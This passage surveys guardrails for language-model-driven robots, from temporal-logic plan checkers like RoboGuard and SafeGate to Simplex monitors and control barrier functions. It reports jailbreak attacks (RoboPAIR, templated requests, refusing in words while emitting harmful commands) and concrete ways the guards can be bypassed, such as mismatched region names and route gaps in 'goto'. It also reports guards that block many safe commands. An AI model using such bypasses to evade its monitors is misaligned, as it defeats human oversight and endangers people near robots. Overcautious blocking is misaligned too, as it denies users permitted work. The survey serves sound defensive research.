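A range check can catch a speed of 80 m/s, but many dangerous commands contain no wrong number. *RoboSafe* (2025), which describes a guardrail for household robots, gives the example of turning on a microwave. The command is safe if the microwave contains food but dangerous if it contains a metal fork. Other hazards build up over several steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. Each call names a real object and stays within every limit, so it would pass the schema, range and reference checks on the pouring robot.

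Engineers who start from such cases argue that the check must evaluate the whole plan together with a description of the scene. The planner's reply can be misleading, so the check also has to examine the plan itself. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in which a model refuses a request in words but still outputs the commands that carry it out.

### The safety chip

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order, and engineers used it on conventional robots long before language models. Yang, Raman and colleagues applied it to robots directed by language models in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024). They use linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of steps with a few operators:

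- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always") holds if $p$ is true at every step from now on.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") holds if $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ ("until") holds if $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before it.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, has a rule that a jar must stay on the table until its lid is closed, because lifting an open jar would spill the contents. As a formula, this is `(jar_on_support) U (jar_closed)`.

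Software can convert such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the robot's steps one at a time. The automaton for the jar starts in the state "open", moves to "closed" when the robot shuts the lid, and moves to "violated" if the robot lifts the jar first. It cannot leave "violated", so the check only has to run through the steps and see whether the automaton ends there.

In the safety chip, a person writes the rules in English and a language model translates them into formulas. An expert then verifies each formula, which is easier than writing one. The software joins the formulas into one and builds the automaton, which it uses to check each action the planner proposes. If an action would break a rule, the software removes it, and a language model explains the violation so that the planner can try again.

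Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on tasks in a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules covered only the order of entering four rooms, and the other covered the use of everyday objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal and the percentage that broke no rule.

| System | Rooms: reached goal | Rooms: broke no rule | Objects: reached goal | Objects: broke no rule |
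|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Safety chip, unverified formulas | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety chip, verified formulas | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The two scores of 100 in the last row for breaking no rule were almost guaranteed, because the automaton that removed unsafe actions also defined which actions were unsafe, and the simulator supplied exact facts about every object. The row above is more informative because it shows what happened without the expert. Translation errors let the robot break rules in 16% of the room runs and also stopped it from finishing tasks it could have done safely.

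The group then tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules per task. When the rules were only in the prompt, the robot followed them all in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. With the safety chip, it always followed them, although the group assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

### RoboGuard

The safety chip needs a rule for each place and object. A general rule such as "do not harm anyone" can't become one fixed formula, because the places to avoid change as people move. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, presented RoboGuard, which writes new formulas for each scene. It works as follows:

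1. Before the robot starts work, an engineer writes a few general rules and a description of the functions the robot offers.
2. As the robot moves, its mapping software maintains a graph of regions and objects. Edges between regions mark where the robot can drive, and each object is attached to a region from which the robot can reach it.
3. A language model applies each rule to this graph, reasoning step by step, and writes formulas. The designers call it the root-of-trust model. It never receives the user's prompt.
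4. Software joins the formulas into a single one, $\varphi_{\text{safe}} = \varphi^{(1)} \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi^{(n)}$, and converts it into an automaton.
5. Software translates the proposed plan into the same symbols, one for each action, and runs it through the automaton.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to reach bay 3, and a worker is standing in aisle 2. In RoboGuard's notation, where `!` means "not", the check would look like this:

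```text
General rule    Do not harm anyone
Scene           person_1 is in aisle_2
Formula         G(!goto(aisle_2))
Proposed plan   goto(aisle_2), goto(bay_3)    rejected at step 1
Repaired plan   goto(aisle_1), goto(bay_3)    accepted
```

The repaired plan keeps the destination and changes only the aisle. This matches Ravichandran and colleagues' description of RoboGuard's output as a plan that follows the original as closely as safety allows. Their published algorithm, however, returns the original plan if the automaton accepts it and the safety formula if not. The formula describes every acceptable plan but doesn't select one, so the planner or some other software still has to find the route through aisle 1.

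Some of RoboGuard's formulas concern order. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, the root-of-trust model generated `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`, meaning that whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must later do something else. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot can stand in the doorway for an hour and still comply if its plan continues afterwards. Signal temporal logic, a related language, can express deadlines and distances. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that linear temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics matter for safety.

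RoboGuard was tested on a planner that used GPT-4o, with three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The tests used ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, and ran all 70 in three simulated environments. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program in which another language model rewrites a request until the planner complies. In the harder of these attacks, RoboPAIR also received information from inside the guard. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

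| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Request in a fixed template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR, with the guard's decisions | – | 2.5 |
| RoboPAIR, with the decisions and the map | – | 2.9 |
| RoboPAIR, with the decisions and the formulas | – | 3.8 |
| RoboPAIR, with all of these | – | 5.2 |

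The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and with none when RoboGuard was used. With only 35 requests, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%. In one of these runs, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. It added a formula when the robot found someone.

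When the root-of-trust model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step, the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It reached 25.7% when the researchers also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random.

### What the theorem leaves open

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The proof is that each plan corresponds to exactly one sequence of symbols, the automaton accepts only sequences that satisfy the formula, and only accepted plans go forward. This is an advantage over asking a model whether a plan is safe, because clever wording can't change which sequences the automaton accepts. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the same point about verified checks in general, but adds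 that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict.

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover incorrect formulas. In their tests, the root-of-trust model missed rules that involved complicated timing or subtle meanings, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports that in its experiments, every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because of an incorrect formula.

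A small naming error can disable a rule. In one of RoboGuard's published examples, the formula for hazardous areas forbids `construction_1`, while the planner calls the region `construction_area_1`. Another formula in the same example uses the planner's name and forbids the region because a person was standing there. If both names mean the same region, the hazard rule had no effect, and the robot could have entered the site as soon as that person left.

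A correct formula can fail too, if the symbols in the plan leave out part of what the robot does. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in RoboGuard. The function `goto` takes a destination, and the navigation software chooses the route. In the warehouse, the planner could respond to the rejection by dropping its first step and submitting only `goto(bay_3)`. The automaton would accept this plan, but the robot might still drive through aisle 2. `inspect` has a similar gap, since it also drives the robot to the object.

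Das and colleagues ran 14 instructions through the planner and RoboGuard on fixed maps, without a physical robot. RoboGuard produced the right formula for every map but still accepted two plans whose shortest route crossed the forbidden construction area. It correctly blocked two others and correctly accepted five. The remaining five ended in errors because the planner described an inspection with an object and a question, while the checker takes a single value. An engineer has to make sure the robot treats such an error as a refusal.

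Their remedy is to write down what each action can involve, which they call an action contract. The contract for `goto(bay_3)` lists every route that the navigation software might take. Software then searches all combinations of the robot's location, the automaton's state and the current step of the plan. With $|V|$ regions, $|Q|$ automaton states and $m$ steps, there are at most

$$|V| \cdot |Q| \cdot (m+1)$$

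combinations. For a map of 100 regions, a two-state automaton and a one-step plan, that is 400. If none of them breaks a rule, the plan is safe on that map. If some do, the search can look for the shortest safe route to the same destination, which is the repair that RoboGuard's algorithm leaves to others. In 90 tests on artificial maps with a hazard on the shortest route, it found a safe route in 72 and established that the other 18 had none within the permitted length. On the largest maps, a search typically took about 2 ms or less.

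A safe route helps only if the navigation software follows it. In one test case, two routes were equally short but only one was safe, so safety depended on which one the software chose. The MCP server in the warehouse would therefore have to send Nav2 the whole route or mark aisle 2 as closed on Nav2's map. For a fixed forbidden area, closing it on the map worked as well as the full search in all 90 tests. The search is more useful for rules that depend on earlier steps, such as allowing the robot to enter an area only after it passes a checkpoint.

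### RoboGuard in an independent comparison

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards on the same simulated household robot, using 300 harmful instructions, five kinds of attack and 300 safe instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guard, 47.7% of the attacks ended in harm. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.9%, a much smaller improvement than in its designers' tests, which used a robot that drives around and inspects things. The tasks in this comparison instead involved hazards such as fire and poisoning.

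In the benchmark, harm fell by more than RoboGuard's reported interventions can explain. RoboGuard intervened in 18% of the attacks, yet the share that ended in harm fell by 24 percentage points. The gap was larger with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, where RoboGuard intervened in about 7% of attacks and harm fell by 18 points. Wang and colleagues credit replanning, but replanning starts only after the guard rejects a plan. Perhaps they recorded no intervention if a revised plan eventually passed. Otherwise, something else in the set-up must have reduced the harm.

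Llama Guard 3 Vision, a much simpler guard trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, did slightly better than RoboGuard. It read only the text of the instruction and reduced harm to 20.1%. It wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe instructions and took well under a second per task, compared with 7.6 seconds for RoboGuard. This weakens the case for using temporal logic to block openly harmful requests. However, the benchmark contains no ordinary requests that become dangerous because of the scene, such as "turn on the microwave" when there is a fork inside, and a classifier that reads only the instruction can't detect that danger.

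RoboSafe, which also checks each action against the scene, had the opposite problem. It blocked 91% of the safe instructions, although it reduced harm to 5.8%, the lowest of the six. Its designers had reported that it hardly changed the robot's performance on ordinary tasks.

Nearly all of the delay comes from the language models. In the worst case, reasoning in temporal logic becomes extremely slow as formulas grow, but robot rules are usually short. Das and colleagues found that RoboGuard's automaton checked a plan in about half a millisecond.

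### SafeGate and task contracts

RoboGuard can only accept or reject a plan. If a person asks for "the bottle from the fridge" and the robot doesn't know what is in the bottle, the right response is to ask. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that can also ask. SafeGate checks the command before the planner writes a plan, then checks the plan, and monitors the robot as it works.

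The design borrows from two international standards, ISO 12100 on the safety of machinery and ISO 13482 on personal care robots. ISO 12100 distinguishes between a hazard, a hazardous situation in which a person is exposed to it, and the harm that may follow. A hot cup is a hazard, and carrying it past a toddler creates a hazardous situation. Obi and colleagues adapted their hazard categories from the two standards but didn't implement either in full, so using SafeGate doesn't make a robot compliant.

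A language model first checks for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Consequential hazards are those that remain after the task, such as a box left on the stairs. The model checks for each kind three times, considering the command alone, then the surroundings as well, and finally the person the robot is serving. It must list missing information instead of assuming that everything is fine. It then matches each hazard to a human-written template that contains the conditions for preventing it.

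Ordinary code makes the decision by applying these rules in order:

1. Reject the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template, until someone writes one.
4. Defer if critical information is missing or the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
5. Otherwise, authorise the command.

For an authorised command, the software fills in the templates to produce a task safety contract. The contract has three parts: invariants, which must hold throughout the task; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the robot at once. A contract for bringing someone hot coffee might contain these conditions:

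```text
Invariant         The cup stays upright while the robot holds it
Guard             Before handing over the cup, the person is awake and seated
Abort condition   A child comes within 1 m of the cup
```

The planner receives the contract along with the command. Software then steps through the finished plan without running it, updating the position of each object and person, and checks the conditions at every step. If no plan passes after a set number of attempts, the software rejects the command. During the task, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions before and after it. Once the monitor has stopped the robot, it blocks all further actions.

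These checks happen between actions, so none of them runs during the 15-second drive to bay 3. Rules about distance and speed therefore need a check inside the controller, such as a control barrier function, which corrects commands continuously.

Obi and colleagues tested the first part of SafeGate, up to the decision, on a benchmark of 230 commands. They compared it with RoboGuard, with two language models that received only a prompt, and with SELP. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SELP generates several temporal-logic formulas, selects one by vote and restricts the planner to plans that satisfy it. In the table, a safe command counts as blocked if the system rejected or deferred it.

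| System | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0 | 40 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0 | 73 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | cannot defer |

SafeGate authorised no unsafe commands, but neither did GPT-4o or Gemini on their own. Its structure helped it block far fewer safe commands than they did. Of the six safe commands it blocked, it deferred four and rejected two. It did worse on ambiguous commands, where it should have asked for clarification but did so in only 28% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. SafeGate may be too willing to decide when information is missing, which deferral should prevent.

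The same group wrote the first templates and put together the benchmark, so SafeGate may do worse on hazards that its designers didn't have in mind. Even on similar commands, a result of 0 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a further simulator test with 30 hazardous tasks, SafeGate blocked them all and RoboGuard authorised 28, but a system that blocked everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. The contracts are the newest part of the design and have the least evidence. Obi and colleagues tried them on a real robot and found them useful, but report no figures.

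### Judging long plans without written rules

Temporal logic and templates both need people to write rules in advance. Altaweel and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a language model judge whether a plan is harmful. They tested this on 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator, after inserting harmful behaviour into some of them, as in the bleach example. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones.

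The paper compares three methods. In the simplest, the model judges the whole plan at once, using the full description of the house. The second works the same way, except that software first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description. PROTEA, the main method, also removes these objects, but the model then judges one action at a time, and a second call to the model updates a record of where everything is and what it contains. This record should help the model connect the bleach to the coffee many steps later.

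PROTEA helped the weaker judges. With the simplest method, Phi-4 caught only 51% of the harmful plans and Mixtral-8x22B caught 53%, and both did worst when the harmful steps were far apart. Removing irrelevant objects raised these rates, and judging step by step gave the best results, even in the hard cases. The stronger judges gained nothing from judging step by step. The table gives the percentage of harmful plans that the simplest method and PROTEA each caught, and the percentage of each method's alarms that were correct.

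| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct alarms | Step by step: caught | Step by step: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 96.3 | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 |

When these models judged single actions, they flagged steps that merely looked suspicious, such as walking towards a rubbish bin. They also classified waste as harm, for instance when the robot threw away clean towels. When given the whole plan, they could identify the bin's purpose as harmless.

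These are small or older models, and current ones can keep track of much longer texts. Judging the whole plan at once is therefore probably the better starting point for a strong model today. The model would still miss some harmful plans, and unlike an automaton, it isn't guaranteed to apply any rule consistently.

### Can one language model guard another?

All the systems since the safety chip rely on a language model somewhere in the check. In RoboGuard it writes the formulas, in SafeGate it looks for the hazards, and in PROTEA it makes the decision. The obvious objection is that a model will tend to make the same mistakes as the planner it guards. The chance of harm is

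$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harmful plan}) \times P(\text{guard misses it} \mid \text{harmful plan}).$$

If the planner's and guard's errors were independent, the second factor would be the guard's ordinary error rate. Shared errors make it larger, because the guard is then likely to miss the same plans that the planner gets wrong. In RoboGuard's own tests, the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks prepared on the unguarded planner fell from 92.3% to 2.3%, so this factor was about 2.5%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, about half of the harm remained.

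Ravichandran and colleagues reply that they keep the root-of-trust model away from the user. It receives the rules, the robot's functions and the map, so an attacker who deceives the planner with a fictional story can't pass the same story to the guard. Their results support this: even an attacker with full information about the guard succeeded only 5.2% of the time. An attacker could still reach the guard through the map, because the guard reads the names of objects and places from it.

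Isolation doesn't prevent mistakes that both models make on their own. RoboGuard's guard and planner both ran on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o fails to identify that a certain cleaning product gives off toxic fumes when heated, the planner may heat it and the guard won't write a formula forbidding it. Using a model from another company might reduce this overlap, but Ravichandran and colleagues didn't test that. SafeGate has the same gap, because its code defers when the model reports a hazard that has no template but authorises the command if the model misses the hazard altogether.

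Engineers can limit the damage by giving the model less to decide. In the safety chip, an expert approves every formula before the robot uses it, which isn't practical when the formulas change with each scene. An expert could instead approve a template once, such as "never enter a region that contains a person", and ordinary code could fill in the regions from the map. The language model would then handle only the cases that no template covers. Approved rules still can't stop a hijacked mission that breaks none of them, such as delivering the bin to a thief. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) is about this kind of attack.

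## Enforcing limits in the robot's controller and hardware

Some engineers put the decisive check next to the motors, in simple code or circuitry that runs on every control cycle and always gives the same output for the same inputs. It keeps running during a long drive that a plan check has already approved, and it also covers velocity commands from a program that a model wrote earlier. The check enforces its limits even if the planner is wrong, slow or controlled by an attacker, as long as every path to the motors passes through it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation.

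### The Simplex architecture

The basic design predates language models by decades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories that kept outdated control software because a bug in an upgrade could stop the plant. Running the software on several computers and using the majority's output doesn't solve this problem, because an upgrade has no effect until most of the computers run it, and from then on its bugs affect the plant too.

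The Simplex architecture pairs a new controller, which may perform better but nobody fully trusts, with a simple controller that engineers can verify. A monitor lets the new controller run the machine and switches to the simple one when the machine approaches a dangerous state. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated the architecture on a system that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

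The monitor can reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest, which is easier than working out whether each command is correct. Sha gives this rule in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

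Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the monitor as a short procedure that runs on every cycle:

1. Predict where the machine will be after one cycle of the requested command.
2. Check whether the trusted controller could keep the machine safe from there.
3. If it could, pass the command on. If not, run the trusted controller.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 0.8 m/s towards a worker who is standing still, and must keep a minimum distance. Its trusted controller brakes at 1 m/s², which stops the robot in $0.8^2/2 = 0.32$ m. The monitor lets the robot continue at full speed until one more cycle would leave it less than 0.32 m from the minimum distance, and then the robot brakes.

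The second step matters because a machine that hasn't broken any rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the rules now from the smaller set in which the controller can keep satisfying them.

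For a robot with many joints, that smaller set can be very hard to calculate. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that in many methods for building safe controllers, the number of states explodes as a system gains dimensions. An alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre on every cycle and accept the command only if the simulated machine ends up somewhere known to be safe. If the simulation finds no safe manoeuvre, the machine follows the last safe one it found. Engineers then don't have to verify the backup controller in advance, but they need an accurate simulation.

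Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to add any bugs they liked to the control program while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify for such a guarantee. Faults in the untrusted software must not corrupt the trusted part, and the trusted part must run on time and work correctly despite those faults. In the 1995 design, the trusted part therefore handles all communication with the outside, and can have a higher priority on the processor so that a runaway program can't delay it. The same requirements apply to a robot with a language model, because the monitor can't protect anyone if the planner's software can rewrite its limits or use up its processor time. Sha suggests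 putting the trusted part on its own programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect it.

Simplex was designed for software faults. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail after a physical fault, because the machine no longer behaves as the designers assumed. If worn brakes slow the warehouse robot at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 0.64 m to stop, and a monitor that waits until only 0.32 m remains will act too late.

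### A backup controller that pilots kept switched on

One system of this kind saved a pilot in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues describe the pilot as the untrusted controller in this case, and say the design would work the same way for any other source of commands.

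The system's developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Pilots could turn the system off, so it protected them only if they tolerated it. One pilot said that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find out what pilots would accept, researchers in 1995 had them fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that the system should wait until about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still avoid a crash.

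False alarms do less harm in other machines. A lift can have a much more sensitive detector than a jet, because it is better to annoy people by reopening the doors unnecessarily than to injure someone by closing them. A warehouse robot is more like a lift than a jet in this respect.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly between two controllers, which can wear out parts or alarm passengers. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is non-negative when the state is safe. The safe set is

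$$C = \{x : h(x) \geq 0\}.$$

For the warehouse robot, let $h$ be the distance to the nearest person minus the minimum distance. If the minimum is 0.5 m and the person is 1.5 m away, $h$ is 1.0 m.

The robot stays safe if $h$ never falls below zero. One way to ensure this is to forbid $h$ to decrease at all, but the robot could then never approach anybody. The barrier condition lets $h$ decrease more slowly the smaller it gets:

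$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. (Ames and colleagues allow a more general increasing function of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$.)

To see why this works, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right) \geq 0.$$

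The product never decreases, so $h(t) \geq h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If $h$ starts positive, it may shrink towards zero but can't reach it. If an error has already pushed the robot out of the safe set, $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha h$ is positive and the condition requires the robot to move back towards safety.

The next step is to find a command that satisfies the condition and changes the request as little as possible. Ames and colleagues describe the robot's motion as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ covers what happens without a command and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the command $u$. If the planner's side requests $u_{\text{req}}$, the filter solves

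$$\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{req}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \geq -\alpha h(x).$$

The terms $L_f h$ and $L_g h\,u$ are the parts of $\dot h$ that come from $f$ and from the command, respectively. The optimisation problem is a quadratic program, a type that computers solve quickly. If it has only one constraint and no limits on the command, the solution is given by a formula.

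### Working out the nearest safe speed

Suppose the robot approaches a person at speed $v$ while the person walks towards it at speed $w$. The gap closes at $v + w$, so $\dot h = -(v + w)$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$v \leq \alpha h - w.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, $h = 1.0$ m and the person stands still, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The nearest safe command to a request for 0.8 m/s is therefore 0.5 m/s. The table shows what happens to the same request in other situations.

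| $h$ | Person | Highest approach speed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | Standing still | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s, unchanged |
| 1.0 m | Standing still | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | Standing still | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1.0 m | Walking away at 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s, unchanged |
| 1.0 m | Walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | −0.5 m/s | Retreat at 0.5 m/s |

The filter limits only the robot's speed toward the person. If a robot that can move in any direction travels at 0.8 m/s at an angle of 60° from the direction of the person, it approaches them at only 0.4 m/s, and the filter doesn't change the command.

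The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the robot slows down. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the filter starts to slow a robot moving at 0.8 m/s when $h$ reaches 1.6 m, whereas the Simplex monitor braked at 0.32 m. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but it then has to brake harder. While the robot moves at the limit, it decelerates at $\alpha v$, so if its brakes can manage 1 m/s² at 0.8 m/s, $\alpha$ can be at most 1.25 per second.

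The last row of the table shows where the guarantee can fail. As the person keeps approaching and $h$ shrinks, the speed at which the robot must retreat to satisfy the condition rises from 0.5 m/s towards 1 m/s. A robot that can reverse at only 0.3 m/s loses 0.7 m of its margin every second, so $h$ reaches zero after about 1.4 seconds. If a shelf behind the robot stops it from reversing at all, $h$ reaches zero after one second. The theorem requires that in every state, at least one command within the motors' limits satisfies the condition, and no such command exists when a slow robot faces a person who keeps approaching. At best, the robot can stop before the person reaches it.

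The condition can also be impossible to satisfy when two people approach the robot from opposite ends of an aisle. Liang's *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics* proposes a filter of this kind that runs beneath a language model, on a small real-time computer in the robot's body. When the constraints conflict, the robot slows down, holds its position or makes an emergency stop. Liang says the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot, timely sensor readings and an optimisation that has a solution.

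### What a late reading does to the margin

Suppose the sensor reports $h = 1.0$ m, but the reading is 0.4 seconds old. In that time, the robot has moved forward at 0.5 m/s and the person has walked towards it at 1 m/s. The true margin is

$$1.0 - 0.4 \times (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.4\ \text{m}.$$

The filter orders a retreat at 0.5 m/s, but the condition requires 0.8 m/s. An engineer can prevent this by subtracting from the measured gap the most it could have shrunk since the reading. At the same speeds, a delay of 0.4 seconds reduces the margin by 0.6 m. A reading that is two seconds old, about the time a language model needs for one turn, would reduce it by 3 m, and the robot could hardly move near people. This is the main argument for putting distance checks beside the motors rather than in the planner's loop.

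A sensor that stops updating is worse than a slow one, because the filter may keep acting on the last distance it received. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that detects stale or failed signals. The F-16 disables its automatic pull-up when a supporting system fails, because a pull-up based on wrong data could kill the pilot. For a warehouse robot, stopping is usually the better response. Neither response helps if the data are fresh but false, for instance because an attacker has spoofed the laser scanner.

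### SAFER

Someone has to decide which distances a barrier function should enforce. The SAFER system, described in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025), assigns part of this job to a language model. One model plans the task, and a second reviews the plan for hazards and writes constraints such as "Robot 1 must not collide with table A". Software converts these sentences into barrier functions. It represents a table as a fixed shape that the robot must stay out of, and a person as a moving zone whose size can depend on the person's role. The controller then enforces the barriers without calling either model.

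Khan and colleagues tested the planning half on 40 simulated tasks for teams of robots. Another language model counted the safety violations in each plan against 15 criteria. The table shows the averages per task across all five scenes.

| System | Violations | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without SAFER | 34.7 | 17.7 |
| SAFER with GPT-4o | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| SAFER with DeepSeek-R1 | 7.8 | 19.3 |

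With GPT-4o, adding SAFER cut violations by 47%. The paper's larger figure, 77.5%, compares SAFER on DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o alone, so it reflects both SAFER and a stronger model. Even the best version averaged nearly eight violations per task, though these are hazards that a language model counted in the plans and don't measure accidents.

These results concern only the plans. The evidence for the barrier functions is a demonstration in which two robot arms on wheeled bases packed a spray can into a box. When a person approached, the first arm moved back, then later finished the job. A motion-capture system tracked the robots and objects, and the person wore a tracking helmet, so the controller had far better data than it would in most workplaces.

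The demonstration shows that a rule in plain language can become a limit in a fast control loop. But any error in the rule carries over to the barrier. If the reviewing model doesn't mention table B, for example, the controller has no barrier for it, and the mathematical guarantees don't cover it. An engineer could prevent the worst omissions by giving the robot permanent barriers around every person and known obstacle, and letting the model add barriers but not remove them.

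### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

Most guardrails for language models refuse when they detect a problem. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusal can itself be dangerous, because a car that approaches an obstacle at speed will hit it if the guardrail merely rejects the next steering command. Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. It applies the idea of a safe set to an agent that receives only a text description of its surroundings, $z$. If $\ell(s)$ measures how far the true state $s$ is from failure, the best margin that any course of action $\pi$ can maintain is

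$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \geq 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

If $V$ is negative, failure has become unavoidable, so the guardrail should step in while $V$ is still positive. Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in a simulator to train a small, one-billion-parameter language model to estimate $V$ and to choose which action to take instead when the guardrail steps in.

In the main test, a car moved at a constant speed past obstacles and the agent could only steer. The table shows how often the car reached its goal or failed when each guardrail chose the steering.

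| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on text descriptions | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and it had little time to reason here. A newer model given several seconds to reason would probably steer better, but the car would travel a long way in that time.

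Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter that took over from another driving model only when it predicted danger. They compared it with a LlamaGuard classifier they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it flagged danger. A real car would have kept moving. When the researchers added a recovery policy to LlamaGuard, it still did little better. It had learned to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened too late for the car to steer away.

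Unlike a barrier function with an accurate model, ReGuard comes with no proof of safety. It also tended to overestimate its ability to recover, identifying as unsafe only 56% of the actions that led to failure despite its recovery attempts. It learned one fixed definition of failure in a simulator, and nobody has shown that it works on a physical robot. The results support ReGuard as a product less than they support the principle behind it, that a monitor must account for what its backup can do in order to intervene at the right time.

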